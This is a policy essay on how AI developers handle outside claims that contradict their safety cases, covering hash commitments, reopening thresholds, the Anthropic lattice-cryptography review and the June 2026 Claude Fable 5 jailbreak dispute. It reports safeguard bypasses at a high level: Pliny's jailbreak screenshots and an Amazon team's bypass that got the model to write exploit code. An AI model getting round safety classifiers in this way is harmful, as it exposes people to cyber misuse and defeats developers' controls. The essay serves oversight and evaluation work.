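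If the report is right, ChatGPT's safeguards failed in some of these cases, which matters for any control argument OpenAI was making at the time. The report also shows that some people ask such questions, so the attackers in a risk model who turn to a chatbot are not purely hypothetical.

It is much weaker evidence about capability, because an expert can confirm that an answer is accurate without knowing whether the user could have found it in a library or acted on it. Pearl's account doesn't give the number of accurate answers or the share of them that concerned biology. The exchanges took place in the same summer as the laboratory trial, in which novices with access to OpenAI's models, among others, rarely completed the core sequence. That result is somewhat reassuring about viruses, but not about poisons, which the trial did not cover.

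A chatbot may provide little uplift even when it helps with an attack. Pearl mentions a report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl remarks that a good book on motocross would probably have helped them as well.

### Checking evidence that stays private

The first thing to try is to have someone else repeat the test in confidence. The claimant gives the prompt and transcripts to an evaluator both sides accept, under an agreement on what the evaluator may publish. SecureBio's early access to GPT-6.2 Astra shows that companies will let outsiders test models with some safeguards off. The evaluator can keep the prompt secret and still publish the model version, the number of attempts, the success test and the result. This would have suited the 2024 one-day vulnerability study,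 which withheld its prompts. The agreement should also let the evaluator publish the result even if it is unwelcome, because otherwise readers will get a selective picture.

Harmless proxy tasks, like those in the trial by Hong and colleagues, are another option. Someone who knows the real task has to say which difficult steps the proxy leaves out.

In cryptography, a claimant can sometimes prove an ability without revealing the method. The widely used encryption system RSA depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to make a very large number. A checker can multiply two secret primes and send the claimant only the product. If the claimant finds the primes for several such products, each as large as those used in real systems, the checker knows that the method works. This test wouldn't work for a theoretical attack that the claimant can't yet carry out.

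Governments can run some tests that companies can't, because they can compare a model's answers with secret information and some of their laboratories are allowed to work with dangerous biological agents. But they may be unable to explain their conclusions, as when US officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of a jailbreak in June 2026.

A claimant who can't publish a finding yet can still prove when they had it by publishing a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The slightest change to the file produces a completely different string, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same one. The claimant joins a long random number r to the report m and publishes

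c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". Later the claimant reveals r and m to an evaluator or to everyone, who can recompute c and see that it matches. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, anyone who suspected that the report read "M succeeded in 6 of 20 runs" could hash that sentence and compare the strings.

The hash ties the claimant to one version of the report. If the developer changes the model in the meantime, the claimant can't quietly alter the report to fit, and the developer can't say that the claimant made it up afterwards. But the hash isn't evidence that the report is true. A dishonest claimant could also publish hashes of 50 different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so a verifier should ask about any that haven't been revealed. Hashing the prompt, the transcripts and the success count separately, each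 with its own random number, lets the claimant reveal the count and keep the prompt secret.

Some findings are public or shareable, but few people can tell what they mean. A developer then needs a panel of experts.

### The review of Anthropic's lattice results

In November 2026 an unreleased Claude model produced four papers' worth of results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that should keep data safe from future quantum computers. These methods use lattices, mathematical objects that resemble regular grids of points in many dimensions. One paper describes a new quantum attack on lattices with a certain extra structure. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use such lattices because the structure makes them efficient. The other three papers support the security of lattices without that structure.

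Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published on 30 November. The reviewers had to determine whether the mathematics was right and whether it endangered anything in use.

Machine-checked proofs did much to answer the first. Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement written in the code, so someone still has to compare that statement with the claim in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but would never accept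 a proof of it. The code can also omit the paper's main theorem, as it did for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that when Anthropic's results came out, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the text of the papers.

The second question needed judgement, because the theorem describes how the cost of the attack grows as the lattices get larger. For lattices with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the cost is n to a power proportional to log n. In simplified form, that is

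cost ≈ 2^(c × (log₂ n)²)

for some constant c. Both standards have n = 256, so log₂ n is 8 and the cost is 2^(64c). If c were 1, the attack would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, which is alarmingly few in cryptography. If c were 20, it would take 2¹²⁸⁰, which no machine could ever perform. The growth rate is the same either way, so a reader who knew only that the theorem was true could not say whether the standards were safe.

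The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible. The group used AI models to help make the estimate, but an error of a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ would not change the conclusion. The standards also become stronger by adding components while n stays at 256, so they do not scale in the way the theorem describes.

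The group expected researchers to improve the attack soon but left open whether any improvement would make it practical. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine methods based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to say which systems their models had tried and failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each.

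Other people could check the panel's conclusion because the papers were public. The next day, Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, reached much the same view in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* and warned that hurried changes were riskier than doing nothing. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

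The panel was less successful at preventing alarm. During the two weeks of private review, people spread false claims that RSA had been broken. The group's website appeared on the last weekend, listing 21 members and a statement marked as forthcoming, and many people took this as a sign of disaster. A security engineer at Anthropic drew attention to the site, although he said the group was independent of the company. Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) notes that the site did not explain how the group chose its cases or whether it had any formal authority.

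Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blames the commentators for not waiting for the disclosure, and points out that verifying a proof does not by itself establish its implications for security. She has a point, but a panel that had existed for a year with published rules would have given people much less to speculate about.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

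On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying this cryptography. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies are keeping their methods secret. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, had to distinguish the weaknesses from both the papers and the earlier rumours.

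Some indirect evidence suggests that the secret findings are serious. Two rival companies report finding weaknesses, and the government supports their account. Both companies have also moved up their own switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive. But outside cryptographers still can't tell which systems are affected or how badly, or check whether "not immediate" is accurate. They also can't judge how capable the models are, because they don't know how much the researchers helped.

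Withholding these methods is probably right, because other people could use them before anyone had replaced the affected systems. But it prevents the people most likely to catch a mistake from checking the work. When AISLE published its test of small models, a reader tried the repaired code and exposed the false alarms within two days. A confidential review would have exposed them only if one of the reviewers had thought to try the same thing.

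A checker is easier to trust if it publishes everything except the dangerous part. That includes who chose and paid the reviewers, what they saw and whether any of them disagreed. The checker should also set a date for reconsidering the secrecy, because describing a weakness may become harmless once people have replaced the systems that have it.

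## Deciding whether to reopen the assessment

Reopening an assessment means formally redoing part or all of it after the developer has closed it. Most outside claims don't justify this, and reopening for every claim would occupy evaluators the developer needs for its next model. The developer decides whether to reopen when a claim arrives and again after each test of it.

### Finding the assumption that the claim contradicts

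The evaluators start by copying out the statement in the safety case that would be false if the claim were true. For the doctoral student's claim, this is the statement in M's system card that M cannot break into a well-defended server. If they find no such statement, they record the claim and close it. For example, a report that GPT-6.2 Astra found an unknown software flaw would not contradict the safety case, because OpenAI already acknowledges that the model can do this.

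Evaluators should also look for unwritten assumptions, for example that the tests drew out the model's full ability or that the list of risk models is complete.

Assessments of other models may depend on the same assumption. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the EU's AI Act, relaxes some duties for a model that is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. If a claim overturns the reference model's assessment, the developer can no longer use that comparison to justify the relaxed duties.

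This step is much easier if the developer has listed in advance what would change its mind. The Code requires the report that justifies a model's release to include the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. For M, one condition might be that an outside tester takes over a well-defended server in more than one run in 20, using publicly available tools. A condition such as "new evidence of dangerous capabilities" would be too vague to compare with any particular claim.

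### Five responses

| Response | What the developer does | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the claim and runs no tests | The claim contradicts no assumption, or it is too vague to test and would do little harm if true |
| Spot check | Spends a few hours on account logs, transcripts and a handful of runs | The claim contradicts an assumption, but the evidence is thin |
| Targeted retest | Tests the disputed assumption, with enough runs and a matched control | The claimant has supplied enough detail to repeat the result, or a spot check has turned something up |
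| Full reassessment | Redoes the whole assessment for that type of harm | A retest has confirmed the claim, or the claim exposes a fault that affects many tests |
| Temporary restriction while testing | Limits access until the result is in | Severe harm could occur before the test is finished |

The student's report (Report A) justifies an immediate targeted retest. The virus screenshot (Report B) gets a spot check, and if a biologist finds the visible text useful to an attacker, the developer should run a retest even without the prompt. The hospital intrusion (Report C) justifies a temporary restriction on one account only.

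How much of an assessment to redo after a claim is confirmed depends on what caused the error. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's version history that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, which means letting the model answer several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. But if an outsider had shown that best-of-N pushed a model over a threshold on one task, every evaluation without the technique would have been in doubt, and retesting only that task would not have been enough. If a model's success came instead from a quirk of one type of server, the developer could correct the system card and redo only the tests run on that type.

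A temporary restriction is a separate decision, which the developer can combine with any of the tests. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, h the expected harm per day if it is true and access stays open, and c the daily cost of the restriction. Restricting access is worthwhile when

p × h > c

At a probability of 5%, the daily harm would have to be more than 20 times the daily cost to justify a restriction. The developer can reduce the daily cost, c, by choosing a narrow restriction, such as blocking one kind of request or switching off one tool, rather than withdrawing the model, which would cut off everyone. It should also announce an end date and the test result that would lift the restriction. These measures don't work for a model whose weights the developer has published. In that case, the developer can only warn people and stop distributing copies.

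When several claims are waiting, Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence in the safety case, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose two claims would do equal damage to the safety case. One has a 5% chance of being true and takes two days to test, while the other has a 20% chance and takes 20 days. The evaluators should start with the shorter test, because it would delay the longer one by only two days.

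### What current documents require

A developer's own policy or the law may determine part of this decision. The most important documents are the EU Code, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic summarised the duties in SB 53 when it endorsed the bill.

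| Document | Operative words | Effect of an outside claim about a released model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, July 2025 | "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined" | The developer must update its report if the claim gives it such grounds |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | An extra analysis for a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | No trigger stated |
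| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Safety cases "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" | The company may update the safety case but does not promise to |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold" | The claim may meet one of the recorded conditions |
| SB 53, in Anthropic's summary | "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks" | Depends on what the developer's framework promises |

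The EU Code has the clearest trigger for reopening an assessment. Its examples of reasonable grounds for an update include developments suggesting that the original risk assessment is "materially inaccurate", so an outside claim can force an update even if the model has not changed. The update requires a full risk assessment, but the developer can reuse any parts of the old one that are still appropriate. The Code doesn't define "reasonable grounds". An anonymous screenshot would hardly qualify and a successful retest probably would, but many claims fall between the two.

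The deadline is also loose. Developers should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it, and then have five business days to give it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days, provided the developer promptly sends an interim report. The Code also commits developers to monitor their models after release, and suggests doing so through bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and watching social media. This commitment makes it harder for a developer to defend leaving a claim untested to avoid "becoming aware" of a problem.

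The Code separately requires an updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models, unless their capabilities are unchanged since the last one. A developer could argue that this exception applies because a newly discovered capability was there all along. It would still have to make the update required when an assessment is inaccurate, which has no such exception.

Deadlines are much firmer once harm has occurred. If M's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach at the hospital, the developer has five days to send an initial report. It has two days if the result was a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 10 days if someone died. Each period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that M was the cause. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which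 the Commission can enforce the underlying law, for instance by ordering a recall. Developers may comply with that law without following the Code.

In its policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, the company adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither case covers new evidence about a model that is already publicly deployed. Each Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a claim that arrives the day after that date might not have to appear in a report for almost seven months.

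Anthropic can act sooner, and its scaling policy leaves it free to pause deployment whenever it sees fit. It also has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties. Still, a trigger for outside evidence would be easy to add, because Anthropic has revised the scaling policy four times since it issued version 3.0 in February 2026.

Google DeepMind reassesses a model mainly when a new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Its framework discusses updating safety cases in the process for models that have already reached one of the company's capability levels. An outsider who disputes an inability argument is usually claiming that a model has reached a level the company thinks it has not, and the framework has no dedicated process for that. It does mention external evaluations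 and monitoring after release as evidence to consider "as appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, criticizes the framework for still depending on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's framework treats a single round of elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI also reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If it applies the same standard after release, a claimant would only need to show that OpenAI's reason for ruling out the danger was wrong, not prove that the model is dangerous.

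According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. An outside discovery about an unchanged model fits neither case, although it might meet one of the conditions that OpenAI recorded when it justified the release. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* uses a broader phrase, "when we learn significant new information", but applies it to reviews of the types of risk OpenAI tracks, not to reviews of a particular model's rating.

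SB 53 leaves most of the detail to developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and face penalties for breaking it, so a developer whose framework promises to retest after credible outside claims must do so. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Neither duty specifies when a developer must retest a model. The threshold for "catastrophic" is also high. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the definition covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

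Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law "lacks emergency response" for dangers that ordinary transparency rules would address too slowly. The federal government used export controls when it acted against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Putting numbers on the decision

None of these documents gives a threshold for how likely a claim must be before a developer tests it. An invented example shows how to work one out. Suppose 5% of claims like this one are true and material, meaning that they contradict an assumption the safety case needs. That is about the share of curl's security reports that proved genuine in early 2025. Suppose also that a retest detects 80% of true claims and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones.

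Out of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true, and the retest detects 40 of them and misses 10. Of the 950 false claims, it wrongly confirms 95 and clears 855. The chance that a claim is true is therefore

after a positive result: 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

after a negative result: 10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

After a positive retest, the claim is still more likely false than true. Whether to do a full reassessment anyway depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose missing a true claim is 50 times as bad as having to do a reassessment, and a reassessment would prevent the whole loss. Reassessing is then worthwhile if the claim's probability is above 1/50, or 2%. A claim that starts at 5% is therefore too likely to dismiss without a test. A positive retest raises the probability to 30%, so the developer should reassess, while a negative one lowers it to 1.2%, so the developer can close the claim.

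The developer could also skip the retest and reassess immediately. If a reassessment costs 1 unit, ignoring the claim has an expected cost of 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 units. Retesting first leads to a reassessment in 13.5% of cases and misses a true claim in 1%, so its expected cost is 0.135 + 0.01 × 50, or about 0.64 units, plus the cost of the retest. Retesting first is therefore cheaper than reassessing immediately only if the retest costs less than about 36% of a full reassessment.

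The 2% figure applies to full reassessments, and cheaper tests are worthwhile at lower probabilities. A retest with the same accuracy, at a tenth of the cost of a reassessment, would be worth running at any probability above about 0.5%. So even at 1.2%, the developer might run one more cheap test before closing the claim, provided the test would not fail for the same reasons as the last one.

| Situation | After a positive retest | After a negative retest | Can the developer close after a negative? |
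|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 1.2% | Yes |
| Weak elicitation, so that the retest detects only 40% of true claims | 17% | 3.4% | No |
| Two more reports from independent sources | 87% | 16% | No |
| Two more reports that repeat the original | 30% | 1.2% | Yes |
| A missed claim costs 500 times a reassessment | 30% | 1.2% | No, because the break-even falls to 0.2% |

Weak elicitation makes a negative result much less reassuring. If the developer closed the claim after a negative result from a retest that detects 40% of true claims, its expected cost would be about 1.6 plus the cost of the test, more than if it reassessed immediately. The retest has to detect at least 65% of true claims for a negative result to bring the probability that the claim is true below 2%.

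Few developers can know whether their retests are that good, but they can make a rough estimate by adding previously confirmed claims to the queue without telling the evaluators. If the evaluators detected 16 of 20, the 95% interval for their detection rate would run from 58% to 92%, so the true rate could still be below 65%. Repeating a weak retest with the same scaffold won't help much, since it will still lack whatever tool or technique was missing the first time.

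The rows about extra reports assume that an independent report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so each one multiplies the odds by four. Two more reports turn odds of 1 to 19 (5%) into 16 to 19 (about 46%) before anyone runs a test. But if both reports come from people who saw the same screenshot, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 5%. Before counting reports, the receiver should find out where each person got the prompt and whether they ran it themselves.

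All these inputs are guesses to some degree, but Barrett and colleagues thought that trying to put probabilities on a safety case improved the argument. The cost ratio is the easiest input to distort, because most of the damage from a missed claim may fall on people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own losses might use a ratio of 5 instead of 50. The break-even would then rise to 20%, and even a retest would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about 7% as much as a reassessment. Developers should therefore set the ratio for each type of harm before any claim arrives and include harm to others.

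### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind assigns review of safety cases to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name.

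People who approved a model's release have a reason to reject a claim that they were wrong to do so. The European Commission's Code offers a partial remedy. To benefit from the Code's presumption of compliance, a developer assigns risk monitoring to at least one senior executive who is not also responsible for research or products. That executive would be a sensible choice to decide on outside claims. The team that ran the original tests should explain them but not vote on whether they were good enough.

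For a disputed claim about a severe harm, the developer can also bring in an outside reviewer. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its Risk Reports would work here too. A reviewer's organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review must not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Anthropic also warns against choosing a team whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but following that advice would exclude some of the most experienced firms.

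One common reason to dismiss a claim is that other companies' models can do the same thing. Under Anthropic's policy, if an argument of this kind plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report. The rule doesn't cover individual claims, but it would make sense to extend it to them, because closing a series of claims for this reason could amount to a decision that the board never considered.

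Closing a claim is the easier choice for a developer, so the procedure should favor investigating it. For example, any one evaluator could start a spot check, while closing a claim that contradicts an assumption would require two people, at least one from outside the product team. The people who decide may have little technical background, so Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them the state of the argument visually where possible. A diagram of the safety case with the disputed step marked would let an executive see what else depends on that step.

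### Closing a claim and replying to the claimant

A written reason for closing protects the developer from its own later memory of the case. "Could not reproduce" is too short, because it doesn't distinguish a claim that the evaluators disproved from one that they never properly tested. The developer should choose one of these descriptions:

- **No contradiction:** the claim may be true, but the safety case doesn't depend on its being false.
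- **Explained:** the evaluators found what produced the result, and it was not the capability claimed.
- **Not reproduced:** the evaluators tried and failed, and state the success rate they can rule out.
- **Untested:** they lacked the prompt, the model version or some other essential detail.

Suppose the evaluators repeat the student's test and M succeeds about as often as she reported. They then compare transcripts and discover that her copy of the server still accepted a default password. Once they remove the password, M fails in all 30 runs. The closing record might look like this:

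| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | M took over a well-defended server in 6 of 20 runs |
| Assumption at risk | M cannot break into a well-defended server |
| Tests | 20 runs on the original server, with 7 successes, and 30 on the corrected one, with none. Same model version, scaffold and time limit |
| Reason for closing | Explained: every successful run used the default password |
| What remains possible | A success rate of up to about 11% on the corrected server |
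| Who decided | The head of risk, who had no part in M's release, and an evaluator from another team |
| What would revive it | A success on the corrected server, a better scaffold, or a new version of M |

The student should see this record before it becomes final. She may know that one of her successful runs did not use the password, or that the evaluators' correction also disabled something M needed. If she still disagrees, the record should include her objection, and an evaluator both sides accept can settle the matter. For claims about weapons, the reply can leave out dangerous details.

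A slow reply may arrive after the claimant has published. Under the EU Code, a developer normally cannot delay publication by its independent external evaluators for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, from the day it learns of their findings. It can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. It also promises not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, if they follow its rules. An uninvited claimant like the student may not qualify for either protection, but six weeks is still a reasonable target for answering her.

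If the retest confirms a claim, the developer should say in its reply which sentence of the system card was wrong and when it will correct that sentence. It should make the correction even if it concludes that the capability adds little to what attackers already have. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why each new version of a model report differs from the last, and a developer could publish the same kind of note with a system card.

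### Reviving a closed claim

New evidence can make a claim worth assessing again. In the numerical example, a negative retest left a 1.2% chance that the claim was true. One further report from an independent source would raise this to about 4.5%, above the 2% break-even. Reposts of the original screenshot, however many, would leave the chance at 1.2% because they add no new evidence.

The developer should also reopen a claim when someone supplies whatever was missing, such as the prompt for Report B, or finds a fault in the retest. If the evaluators learn that their scaffold cut M off before it had finished, they should re-examine all the claims they closed using that scaffold. They should also re-examine claims they closed because a filter blocked the model if someone later finds a way past the filter.

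Changes to the model also matter. The EU Code's reasons to update a report include further training, additional tools and more computation per answer. They also include a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, even at a different company. Any of these could make a decision to close the assessment outdated, even if it was correct at the time.

Developers are likely to forget to check all this by hand, so they can keep the test from each closed claim and run it on every new model before release, along with their ordinary evaluations. This takes little work for claims about hacking, because the target already exists.

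Records have to be kept long enough for an assessment to be reopened. Under the Code, developers keep their documentation on serious incidents for at least five years. The same period would suit closed claims and the model versions they concern.

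## A full case: the reports against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and by Friday night nobody could use it. In those four days, two outside parties said they could get past its safeguards: a well-known jailbreaker, who posted screenshots, and a team of researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The Amazon team's finding led the US government to restrict the model.

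### One model in two forms

According to Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers. Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the company's strongest models to find and fix software flaws.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never switched models. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should still not reach anything dangerous.

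Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 was therefore a control argument. The company conceded that the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, but argued that ordinary users could not reach that ability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers inside and outside the company, including the US government, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company expected people to find narrow jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak would contradict its argument only if it let users do something they could not do with weaker models.

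### Pliny's screenshots

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny's screenshots covered cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. The prompt matters least, because Anthropic publishes its own system prompts.

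Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. It said the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content.

A developer should check all of these things, and Anthropic did so quickly, but it published only its conclusions, without saying which outputs came from another model or which model that was. The mix-up could have been innocent. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so someone running several agents at once could easily credit Fable 5 with an answer from Opus 4.8. In that case, the misattributed screenshots would be evidence that the classifiers had worked.

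Outsiders also can't check that the remaining outputs were harmless without seeing their full text and the public sources that contain the same information. The usage review is only moderately reassuring, since a later search may also miss a harmful exchange that a classifier missed at the time.

The company also argued that Pliny had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, which has long been possible with nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers had kept running. The distinction is fair, but refusal training is one layer of Anthropic's defence, so Pliny may well have defeated a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. Others could do this too, since the bounty company 0DIN counted 11 already known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8.

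Pliny's claim was probably as weak as Anthropic said, but the public record still amounts to one party's word against the other's.

### How Amazon's finding reached the White House

The Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's.

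Other accounts differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Mowshowitz has an anonymous source who says much the same, but he also notes in *The Once and Future Fable* that, according to the Financial Times, Jassy had discussed only broader concerns. Amazon has said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

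It matters who asked for the test because, if officials had invited several companies to attack Fable 5, Amazon's result was the first success among an unknown number of attempts. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. None has said publicly whether it had found its own bypass or had only heard about Amazon's.

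### The order of 12 June

According to a source at Anthropic quoted by Axios, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Officials say they had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks described the bypass as a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities.

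The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone.

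Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that Fable 5 would pose a foreseeable national security risk if its safeguards were easy to jailbreak. Anthropic had said publicly for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Even a small chance that anyone with an account could now use the model's dangerous abilities might justify taking it offline for a few days, so the government did not need proof before it acted.

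The form of the restriction is harder to defend. Lutnick set no end date and named no test result that would lift it. He also included Mythos 5, although its users already had most of the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. As a result, Glasswing partners could no longer use Mythos 5 to repair their software. Defense One (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) learned they would also lose access.

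Anthropic's decision to keep Fable 5 online that Friday was also questionable. Its reason was that other models could do the same thing, which it had confirmed for at least one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it had not had time to find out what else the method might make possible. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access, and called the company "overly confident". Mowshowitz considers the government's claim nonsense but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down first and argued afterwards, because a future request might have better grounds. Voluntarily pausing only Fable 5 would also have left Mythos 5 available to its partners.

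### What the government had in hand

The government has never published its evidence. Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. The company therefore had to guess part of the claim it was testing. Officials could have avoided this by giving it the written report and marking the findings that worried them.

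At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He added that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. His testimony suggests that an assessment existed before the order, but without a date, method or result for it, outsiders cannot tell whether it covered the Amazon finding.

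Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked for these details in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), dated 18 June. They requested an explanation of the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and what would lead it to withdraw the order. An evaluator would want answers to the same questions before recommending a suspension, but Kessler answered few of them in testimony.

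The Amazon report may not have been the main reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over its list of Mythos partners, which included a South Korean telecom company they suspected of ties to China. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used Amazon's bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Mowshowitz says The Verge later traced this suspicion to an earlier, separate incident.

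If officials mainly feared that Mythos was spreading too widely, no test of the jailbreak could have settled the dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department often sends companies private letters like this one, such as those about chip exports to China, but had never sent one so broad. Because officials kept their reasons private, Anthropic could not know whether it was answering the right objection.

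### Anthropic's retest

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and gave the same problems to weaker models. On 30 June, Anthropic published two results:

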